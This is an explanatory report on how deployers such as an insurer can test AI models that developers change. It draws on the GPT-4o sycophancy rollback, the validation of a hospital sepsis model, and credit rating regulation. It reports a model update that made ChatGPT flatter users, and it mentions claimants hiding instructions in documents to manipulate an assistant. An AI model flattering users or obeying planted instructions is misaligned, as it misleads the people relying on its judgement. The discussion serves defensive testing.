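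The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Results on standard evaluations were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users. An insurer would worry about other failures, such as an assistant agreeing with a claims handler who has already decided to refuse a claim.

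Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So within a week ChatGPT users had the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the update and its reversal but not the change to the system prompt. OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

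OpenAI's two accounts, this one and the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, both place the update in ChatGPT. It reached both free and paying users, since The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported separate rollbacks for the two groups. Firms that build products use the API, the interface through which their software sends requests, and whether they got the update depends on the model name they requested. A researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* said that the GPT-4o API was using a version from late 2024, which predated the update.

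The API also offered chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias that OpenAI could point to successive versions of the model. OpenAI described it as pointing to the version currently used in ChatGPT, which suggests that it carried the update. But Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on launch day that the update was not yet available through the API. OpenAI's release notes mentioned the alias when announcing a March update but not when announcing the April one, and the API changelog has no entry for the April update. A firm using the alias could not have determined from these records whether it served the sycophantic model, and the question is still unresolved. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page lists no dated version that the firm could have chosen instead.

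OpenAI still offers a moving alias, now called chat-latest, which it last updated on 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use, and deployers should follow that advice.

### Changes the deployer makes itself

The insurer's own changes can also invalidate the developer's tests. It might fine-tune the model (train it further on examples such as old claim letters), connect it to a policy database, or add its own filter.

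*Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably establish whether it will stay well behaved after a later update. Two models can give the same answers to every test question and still differ inside, so the same further training might make one misbehave and leave the other unharmed. This doesn't show how likely fine-tuning on the insurer's own claim letters is to cause trouble, and fine-tuning can be harmless. The insurer should still treat the fine-tuned model as a new one and repeat every test it depends on, including tests of behaviour unrelated to the letters.

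A filter built for one version of a model may fail on the next. Some filters work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted those numbers by about one degree of angle and measured how well a safety classifier separated harmful text from harmless text. Its score fell from 85% to 50%, which on this measure is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so an operator watching the confidence readings might not notice the failure. The shifts were artificial, and a real update might do less damage or more. But if the insurer builds a filter of this type, it should retest the filter whenever the model changes, even if the model has improved.

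Added tools are harder to test because their effects depend on how they are combined. Neumann and Singh observe that an agent may choose its tools while it is working, though their argument is conceptual and they give no failure rate. The insurer might test an assistant that reads a policy and then drafts a summary, and later find the live assistant searching the web for repair prices between those steps. The insurer can reduce the number of combinations by allowing only the tools it has tested, and it should test those tools together.

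### Pinned versions, notices and regression tests

Pinning means calling a fixed version of a model instead of an alias. It protects a deployer from changes like DeepSeek's, which put new weights under an old name. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine developers documented versions that customers could pin. Deployers can't reliably tell from the name alone whether a version is fixed. Anthropic's identifiers since Claude 4.6, for example, have no date but still refer to fixed versions. The component safety case described earlier would depend on pinning.

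Pinning a model version may not prevent changes to the filters, monitoring or serving software. OpenAI's image fix in September, for example, applied to models whose names stayed the same. Developers also eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. The insurer will eventually have to switch versions, and it is better to switch while the old one is still available for comparison.

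Change notices cover only what the provider has noticed and thinks worth mentioning. Eight of the nine developers kept a public changelog, but only two marked the changes relevant to safety. Even a diligent provider can't warn customers about an effect it has missed, as OpenAI missed the sycophancy.

That leaves regression tests, in which the deployer runs the same cases before and after a change and compares the results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift for systems that choose among a few outcomes:

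D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

g₁(x) is the outcome the old version chooses for case x, g₂(x) is the new version's choice, and D is the share of cases on which they differ. The insurer's outcomes might be "pay in full", "reduce", "refuse" and "ask a handler". A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes, but the insurer can use the differing cases to choose which claims to review. D doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same. If both versions recommend refusing a claim but the new one invents the policy clause it cites, that doesn't increase D, so somebody has to check the reasons as well.

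Han, Jung and Lee warn in *SURE* that an update can raise the overall safety score and still bring back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 1,000 closed claims wrong and the new one gets 25 wrong. The new version might have corrected 20 errors and introduced 15 others. If all 15 concern flood damage, the insurer should probably reject the update, even though it makes fewer errors overall. Han and colleagues therefore propose comparing the versions case by case on a frozen set of tests. *RADE* would add fresh cases, because a frozen set gradually stops resembling incoming claims.

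The insurer also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If the same version gives different recommendations on 3% of claims when run twice, a D of 3.5% after an update is little evidence that the update changed anything. As with the 3,000 closed claims earlier, a test that finds no faults can't rule out rare ones.

A test run once a month would have had about a 13% chance of falling within the roughly four days that the sycophantic GPT-4o was in service. The insurer could instead run a small set of cases every day and the full set whenever it receives a notice or changes something itself, recording the model identifier, settings and tools each time. It should read the terms before it starts, because some providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their services to build competing products, which seems unlikely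 to affect an insurer testing its own claims assistant.

A regression test can't show whether the developer's evaluations apply to the served model, and it seldom shows which part of the system has changed. But because the insurer ran its original tests on the served model, including its filters, it can rerun them to check whether the results still hold. If they don't, it can send every claim back to a handler while it asks the developer what happened.

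## A hospital sepsis model whose buyers tested it themselves

Hospitals faced the insurer's problem years before anyone sold a large language model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes patient-record software for hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, and Epic supplied the figures on its accuracy. But hospitals could check those figures against their own records of which patients developed sepsis. In 2021 researchers at one hospital published the results of such a check.

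### How to score a sepsis alert

The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and any score that reaches it triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, so it helps a nurse judge how seriously to take an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms.

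Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

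In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the researchers as calling their figure "substantially worse" than Epic's. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but its figure was still inaccurate for Michigan.

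At the threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and in 843 of them the patient had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of the total. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had treated many of the patients with sepsis it flagged promptly anyway, so only 183 of the flagged stays, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

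### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for and don't show when the illness began. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, counting a hospital stay if it met a public-health definition of sepsis, or if a sepsis diagnosis came with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

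The Michigan team ignored scores the model produced after sepsis had begun, because a warning that late is of little use. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which doctors usually place when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had noticed the problem first.

An insurer could make both mistakes when testing a claims assistant. If it scores the assistant against its handlers' past decisions, an assistant that repeats the handlers' errors will look accurate. If the old files still contain notes that a handler wrote after reaching a decision, the assistant can read the answer there. The insurer should ask experienced staff to decide the correct outcome afresh for a sample of claims, and remove from the files anything that would not be there when the assistant sees a new claim.

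Epic told reporters that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The first objection is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the AUC would have stayed the same. Tuning could not have helped much either. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 study, the first version had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could change the threshold and how staff responded to alerts, but not how the model weighed a patient's data.

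Several outside tests found that the model performed poorly, including one in two county emergency departments, reported in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). But Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the AUC across outside tests, from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic's best figure. Another hospital therefore could not predict how well the model would perform there from Epic's figure or Michigan's alone.

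### The revised model at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trained to predict sepsis as clinically defined. Each hospital could refit this version to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Andrew Wong was also the first author of the 2021 study. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each site that caught 60% of cases.

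| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, so the 2021 result no longer applies to Epic's current product. Epic had also described the new version fairly. Its own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, close to the results at Michigan and Oregon and below those at the other two sites.

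A hospital could not have used the vendor's AUC to decide where to set the threshold, even if the AUC was accurate. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. These differences remained even though every site had refitted the model to its own patients.

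The AUC also says little about how often an alert will be right. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer there. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

At MetroHealth, the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of the model's alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity, instead of a fifth. An insurer that screens claims for something rare, such as fraud, should expect mostly false alarms even from a good model.

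The researchers suggest several reasons for the variation. The model seemed better at predicting sepsis that began outside hospital than sepsis that developed in hospital. It did worse at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from single academic centres that treat more complex cases. It also could not give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and laboratories differ in how quickly they produce one. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of the total.

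Nurses may also see worse results than the table suggests, because the table counts each visit once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have substantially reduced the number of alerts without making each one more accurate. A buyer comparing two vendors should check that both counted results the same way.

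The researchers would have preferred to test both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the four hospital groups already depended on the alerts for patient care. Staff who saw them might have ordered more tests and antibiotics, which would have affected which patients the study counted as having sepsis. The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives. An insurer can keep its assistant from influencing the test results by running it alongside its handlers, with its output hidden, before they start to rely on it.

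Some organisations kept using the first version after a bad result was published. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version.

### How many buyers test

Wong and colleagues write in the 2026 study that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them internally. They cite a 2025 *Health Affairs* article by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, who analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built some of their own models. Independent hospitals with little money, which may have the most need to buy a model,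 were therefore less likely to test. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital could answer yes whether its testing was thorough or cursory.

Once a hospital has tested for accuracy, it can test for bias by splitting the same results by group. The 2026 study did this by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences in performance beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. But such a test can miss differences in small groups. Michigan's data included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

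Software developers have a similar gap between concern and practice. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on models that others have trained. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and compared the concerns they heard with 874 reported AI incidents. Developers were generally well aware of safety problems but often didn't check for them adequately early on, particularly when choosing a model. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance.

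Most of the study's interviewees came through Hugging Face, where developers can often download a model's weights, so the findings may not apply to firms that buy access to Claude or GPT-6. The sample is also too small to show how common poor checking is across the industry.

### A disclosure rule and its removal

For a short time, US hospitals had a federal rule to help them question vendors. It applied to software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals used certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC (2023) set the new requirements to begin on 1 January 2025.

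Vendors of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these facts covered who had built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data and known limits, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks. A hospital with such a card for the first Epic model could have asked how Epic defined sepsis and whether antibiotic orders were among the inputs. The hospital would still have had to test the model to learn how it performed on its own patients, but it could have used the card to decide what to test.

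ONC then decided to withdraw the requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to remove 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model cards. The final rule removed only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it still removed the model cards. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few amendments taking effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirement will have lasted just under two years.

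ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules should address algorithm safety. The first point is probably true but overlooks the cards' main use. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices. It advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. A large hospital group may manage that, though a small one has less power to insist.

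The same article urges hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool, and gives an example close to the insurer's case. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, an AI system approved 62% of requests for treatment. Clinicians reviewed the rest and overturned more than half of the system's decisions not to approve, which raised the approval rate to 84%. An insurer whose handlers must review every recommended refusal can record how often they overrule the tool at almost no extra cost.

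### Failures that a buyer cannot count

Sepsis suits local validation because it is common and hospitals can identify most cases from their records. Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 cases in two months, and Michigan recorded 1,345 in four. Michigan's cases were enough for researchers to estimate the model's sensitivity there to within about three percentage points.

Suppose instead that a model made a dangerous error in one visit in 100,000. Michigan had 32,642 visits in its four months of data, so it could expect about one such error a year. By the rule of three, it would need about three years without such an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The vendor might well have replaced the model by then. Staff would also have to recognise any error when it happened, which is harder when a model writes free text than when it produces a score.

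Counting past cases helps even less against deliberate attacks. Sepsis symptoms don't change in response to a detection model, but a claimant who hides an instruction in a repair estimate can reword it if the first attempt fails. An insurer's closed claims may contain no such attacks, so replaying them cannot show how often next year's attacks would succeed. The insurer can plant its own instructions, as suggested earlier, but it will only test the tricks it thinks of. For the rest, it has to rely more on the developer's testing and on strict limits, such as giving the assistant no way to send a payment.

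## How credit ratings came to be written into financial rules

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A sound borrower may go decades without missing a payment, so investors can learn little from its record about the chance that it will miss the next one. Studying every borrower's accounts would be expensive, so credit rating agencies do that work once for everyone and reduce the result to a letter grade. Regulators began attaching legal consequences to these grades in the 1930s. By 2007, a bond's grade could determine whether an institution was allowed to own it and how much of its own money (its capital) the institution had to hold against losses.

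### What a rating claims

John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909 (Partnoy 1999, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*). Early agencies sold their grades to investors in printed manuals. The best grade is AAA. Bonds graded BBB or better count as "investment grade", and lower-rated bonds are speculative, or "junk".

Weill (2010), testifying for Moody's before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, called a rating "a probabilistic rank ordering of future credit risk". By this definition, Moody's claims that AAA bonds will default less often than BBB bonds, but does not promise a particular default rate for either. Investors often took AAA to mean more than that, and they had some reason to. Mandel (2020) notes in *Credit Rating Agencies* that S&P, another large agency, describes an AAA bond as able to withstand a downturn like the Great Depression. A regulator who writes AAA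 into a rule is relying on that level of safety, which a correct ranking alone does not guarantee.

When credit ratings were only opinions, an investor who disagreed with one could ignore it, and an agency that was often wrong could expect to lose customers.

### Grades with legal consequences

In 1930 an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised a formula that combined the grades of all the bonds a bank held into a single "desirability" score for examiners to use. A year later the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued the first formal rule. Banks could value bonds rated BBB or better at what they had paid for them, but had to write off part of the value of bonds with lower grades. Bond prices were falling at the time, so a bond's grade determined whether the bank had to record a loss on it.

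In 1936 the Comptroller went further and barred banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative", and referred banks to the rating manuals for the meaning of the term. If a bond's status was in doubt, the bank needed support from at least two manuals. Partnoy reports that more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. Bankers protested that the rule would lead banks to think any bond with a good grade was safe. The Comptroller replied in a speech that bank directors remained responsible for their investments and could not meet that duty by looking up a grade. The speech seems to have made little difference. Gilbert Harold, who published a study of bond ratings in 1938, wrote that a bond below BBB could "almost never be sold to a bank". The agencies had previously graded bonds after they went on sale, but borrowers now had good reason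 to get a grade first.

CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2012) describes the agencies' judgements under these bank rules as having "the force of law". State regulators later imposed similar requirements on insurers and also made them hold more capital against lower-graded bonds. Federal rules extended the use of grades to pension funds in the 1970s.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using grades in its net capital rule for brokers in 1975. When a broker calculates whether it has enough capital, it must deduct a percentage, called a haircut, from the market value of each security it owns. A 15% haircut, for example, reduces a $100 million holding to $85 million. The 1975 rule allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with good grades. To keep anyone from setting up an agency simply to sell high grades, the SEC accepted grades only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations",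 or NRSROs. Other regulators then adopted the category. Partnoy argues that this designation protected the few approved agencies from new competitors, which the rules of the 1930s had not done.

In 1991 the SEC tightened the use of grades for money market funds, which many savers treat almost like bank accounts. A fund could buy rated short-term debt only if the required number of NRSROs had given it one of their top two grades. The Securities Industry Association had objected that the agencies had not designed their grades as regulatory tools and did not all apply the same criteria.

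Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, tied capital requirements to credit ratings. Under its standardised approach, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of mortgage securities rated AAA, but $28 million if they were rated BB. US regulators had already adopted a similar scale in 2001. They required $4 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary home loans, so a bank could cut its requirement by more than half by exchanging them for AAA securities made from similar loans.

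### Partnoy's regulatory licence

Partnoy argues that these rules gave the agencies something new to sell besides information. A good rating now carried what he calls a "regulatory license", meaning relief from a legal restriction or cost.

He illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, buyers pay attention to its grades only because they are accurate. Then the government allows people to buy only Grade A meat and approves a few companies to award the grade. Sellers now need a Grade A whether or not the grade is informative. The company can award it to meat bulked out with fat and filler, and will stay in business as long as it keeps the government's approval.

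Partnoy points out that ratings became more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, when regulators were adding rules that relied on them, but not in the decades between. This timing suggests that the rules raised demand for ratings, though demand could also have grown for other reasons, such as larger and more complicated bond markets. A trade from the 1990s shows more directly how a rating could serve as a licence to invest. Some investors were not allowed to hold junk bonds, so bankers put a basket of them into a trust and sold notes that paid an above-market return. S&P first insisted on grading the trust by its weakest bond, but the bankers found ways to get a higher grade. That grade let the investors take a risk that their own rules had forbidden.

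Moody's benefited from the arrangement, but Thomas McGuire, a senior executive there, warned in a 1995 speech at the SEC that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in the agencies' business. Partnoy suspects that Moody's objected because it feared further regulation and expected to do well in open competition. Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2014) puts less weight on the licence and sides with critics who mainly blame the practice of issuers paying for their own ratings, which the next section examines.

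### Why an agency might stop checking

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010; final version published 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose 100 borrowers each want to sell a bond for $100. Half the bonds are sound and worth $104 to investors, and the other half are unsound and worth $94. Investors cannot tell them apart, so they value each bond at the average of $99 and buy none. An agency can spend a total of $60 to find out which bonds are sound. If it gives AAA only to those 50, it can charge each of their borrowers up to $4, the difference between the bond's value and its price, and keep up to $140 after costs. If it gave every bond AAA without checking, investors would learn nothing, the bonds would still be worth $99 to them, and no borrower would pay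 for the grade. The agency therefore rates the bonds honestly even though the borrowers pay it.

Now suppose a rule makes any AAA bond worth $5 more to a bank, because the bank needs less capital to hold it. An agency that checks can charge the 50 sound borrowers $9 each and keep $390. An agency that gives every bond AAA without checking raises the value of an average bond from $99 to $104, so it can charge all 100 borrowers $4 each and keep $400. The agency therefore stops checking.

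With a benefit of only $3, checking would still have been more profitable, at $290 against $200. In this example the agency stops checking when

B > L − C/N

The tipping point for the regulatory benefit of an AAA grade is the loss on an unsound bond minus the cost of checking divided by the number of unsound bonds. With a loss of $6, a checking cost of $60 and 50 unsound bonds, it is $4.80. If the bonds were more complicated and checking cost $100, it would fall to $4. In the full model, the agency also chooses how carefully to check, and a modest regulatory benefit can make it either more or less careful.

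In the model, investors know that the grade has become meaningless, but they pay for it because the regulator still accepts it. The bank may then hold too little capital for the risks it has taken, at the expense of its depositors or the taxpayer. The model shows that agencies could have an incentive to behave this way, but not that they did.

### The mortgage securities of 2000 to 2007

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private-sector companies in the United States had that grade. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010), the Commission's chairman called Moody's "a Triple-A factory" and put the count for 2006 alone at 9,029. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received its top grade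 that year.

To make such securities, a bank pools thousands of home loans and divides the borrowers' payments into slices. Investors in the top slice are paid first, and losses fall on the bottom slice first, so even a pool of risky loans can produce a fairly safe top slice. The middle slices, many rated BBB, were harder to sell. Banks combined these slices from many pools into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they sliced again. The agencies rated about 80% of the new slices AAA.

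The US Senate's investigations subcommittee concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that legal requirements to hold highly rated assets had pressured the agencies to inflate their ratings. This is the mechanism Partnoy described, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Companies also paid for their own ratings, and many of the same rules applied to their bonds, yet the agencies gave very few of them AAA. One reason, which follows from the model, is that CDOs were new and hard to analyse. Another is that a bank could adjust the slices of a CDO until the top one just qualified for AAA, while a company such as an airline can't rearrange its business so easily.

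### Shared errors and forced sales

The AAA grades on CDOs depended on an assumption about how often the underlying slices would fail together. Suppose a CDO contains 100 slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and investors at the top lose money only if more than 20 fail. The chance of that is less than one in ten million if the slices fail independently, but one in 20 if they all fail together or not at all. The agencies gave too little weight to a steep nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit all the slices at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the securities proved highly correlated when prices did fall, and that the banks arranging the deals had believed their own models.

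An investor with a separate model might have made the same mistake. But different investors would probably have made somewhat different mistakes, and some would have refused to buy. By relying on the grade, they all adopted the agency's assumption, often without knowing what it was. Buying CDOs from ten different banks gave no protection against that mistake if one agency had graded them all with the same model.

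The agencies began downgrading mortgage securities in large numbers in July 2007. A downgrade could change the legal position of every regulated holder at once. For a bank under Basel II's standardised approach, a fall from AAA to BB would have raised the capital needed for a $100 million holding from $1.6 million to $28 million. The bank could find the extra capital or sell, and other holders faced the same choice. Their sales drove prices down further, which hurt even investors who were free to keep their securities.

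The Senate panel called the mass downgrades the "immediate trigger for the financial crisis", according to Insurance Journal (2011). Even if that is right, the downgrades did not cause the bad loans, and borrowers would have defaulted whatever the ratings were. The Inquiry Commission also blamed lax lending, heavy borrowing by banks and weak supervision. Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, attributes the crash simply to the agencies' misconduct, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's findings.

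### Did the ratings still work?

In the agencies' defence, Mandel found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those to which Moody's and S&P had given higher grades in 2006 defaulted less often over the following ten years. Partnoy had complained in 1999 that ratings looked accurate partly because agencies corrected them after bad news, but Mandel used the initial grades, so that objection doesn't apply. His paper is a think tank's defence of the issuer-pays arrangement, but the finding is plausible. The 83% figure also measures downgrades rather than defaults, so it overstates how many of the securities failed to pay.

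Ratings can rank securities in the right order and still be much too generous. If regulators expect 1% of AAA securities and 5% of BBB securities to default, and the true figures are 20% and 60%, the ranking is correct but banks holding these securities have far too little capital. Mandel's evidence supports the agencies' claim to rank risk, but not the rules that treated AAA as a fixed level of safety.

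Investors could also benefit from generous ratings. A fund manager who is allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds can earn more by choosing riskier bonds that an agency has rated generously. Mandel points out that fund managers and insurers also have reasons to understate the risk of their holdings to customers and regulators, and to prefer slow downgrades. He cites a 2019 study that found investors demanded higher returns on bonds with inflated ratings. This suggests that at least some of them knew the ratings were inflated, as Opp and colleagues assume, and bought the bonds anyway.

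### What needs a rule and what needs only habit

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, separates "mechanistic reliance" on ratings from the "hard wiring" of ratings into laws and standards. Its *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings* treats hard wiring as a cause of mechanistic reliance, but such reliance can also develop without hard wiring.

The regulatory licence depends on a rule, or at least on some authority whose restrictions a rating can lift. In the numerical example, if the capital benefit disappears, a meaningless AAA is worth nothing, so the agency goes back to checking. Forced selling needs a common trigger, which can come from private contracts as well as from rules. Partnoy describes agreements between banks in which a downgrade obliged one side to hand over more collateral.

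Firms can make the same error out of habit alone. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would not have drawn his particular attention. Capital rules made such a position cheaper to hold, but no rule prevented the bank's management from examining it.

The insurer choosing a claims assistant gets no capital relief for picking a model whose developer describes its risk as "low", so it has no reason to want a flattering assessment that it knows to be wrong. It could still accept flattering assessments out of habit. If a hundred insurers adopt the same model in reliance on the same system card, they will all be exposed to whatever the developer's tests missed. And if their purchasing policies all require them to suspend a model when its developer raises the risk rating to "moderate", they could all lose their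 claims assistants on the same day.

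## Rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

Moody's once sold its grades in printed manuals to the investors who used them. By the time of the mortgage boom, the companies and banks that issued the bonds were paying for the grades, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* reports that issuers had paid for 99% of the grades outstanding from the SEC's recognised agencies in 2011. Regulation gave issuers a reason to want high grades, as the previous section explained. Researchers have tested in several ways whether paying for a grade also raises it.

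### Why the agencies changed who paid

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One reason was free-riding, in which people use information that others have paid for. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an earlier observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. One subscriber could copy a manual for ten others. Even investors who never saw a copy could learn something from a bond's price, which moved when subscribers traded. Agencies therefore collected money from only some of the people who used their analysis, while bonds were becoming more complicated. An issuer pays once and is happy for everyone to see the rating, because well-informed buyers may accept a lower interest rate.

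The agencies also wanted private information. Bush reports that before 1970 their grades did no better than other measures of credit risk, since everyone was analysing the same public accounts. An issuer paying for a grade could give the agency confidential details. US rules against selective disclosure exempted the agencies until 2010, so a company could tell an agency things it could not tell a favoured investor. The switch to charging issuers therefore gave the agencies better evidence as well as a conflict of interest, and anyone proposing to reverse it has to explain where that evidence would then come from.

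### Shopping, leniency and selection

An issuer that chooses and pays its reviewer can get an undeserved pass in several ways, which call for different remedies.

Rating shopping means seeking several judgements and using only the most favourable. It can mislead buyers even if every reviewer is honest. In the earlier example, 10% of models had a serious fault, the test missed 20% of those faults, and a model that passed had about a 2.2% chance of being faulty. Now suppose the seller hires three independent reviewers, each as good as that test, and shows the buyer one favourable report. A faulty model fails to get such a report only if all three reviewers catch the fault, so the chance of a false pass is

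1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

Out of 1,000 models, about 49 of the 100 faulty ones would now pass, along with the 900 sound ones. The chance that a model that passes is faulty rises to about 5.1%. With ten reviewers to choose from, it would be about 9.0%, so the report would be almost worthless.

If the buyer saw all three reports and insisted on three passes, a faulty model would get through 0.8% of the time, and the remaining risk would fall below 0.1%. The reviews are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the seller discloses. If the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the seller gains less by shopping for a pass and the buyer gains less from seeing every report. An insurer can therefore learn a lot by asking a vendor how many reviews it commissioned and whether it has shown them all.

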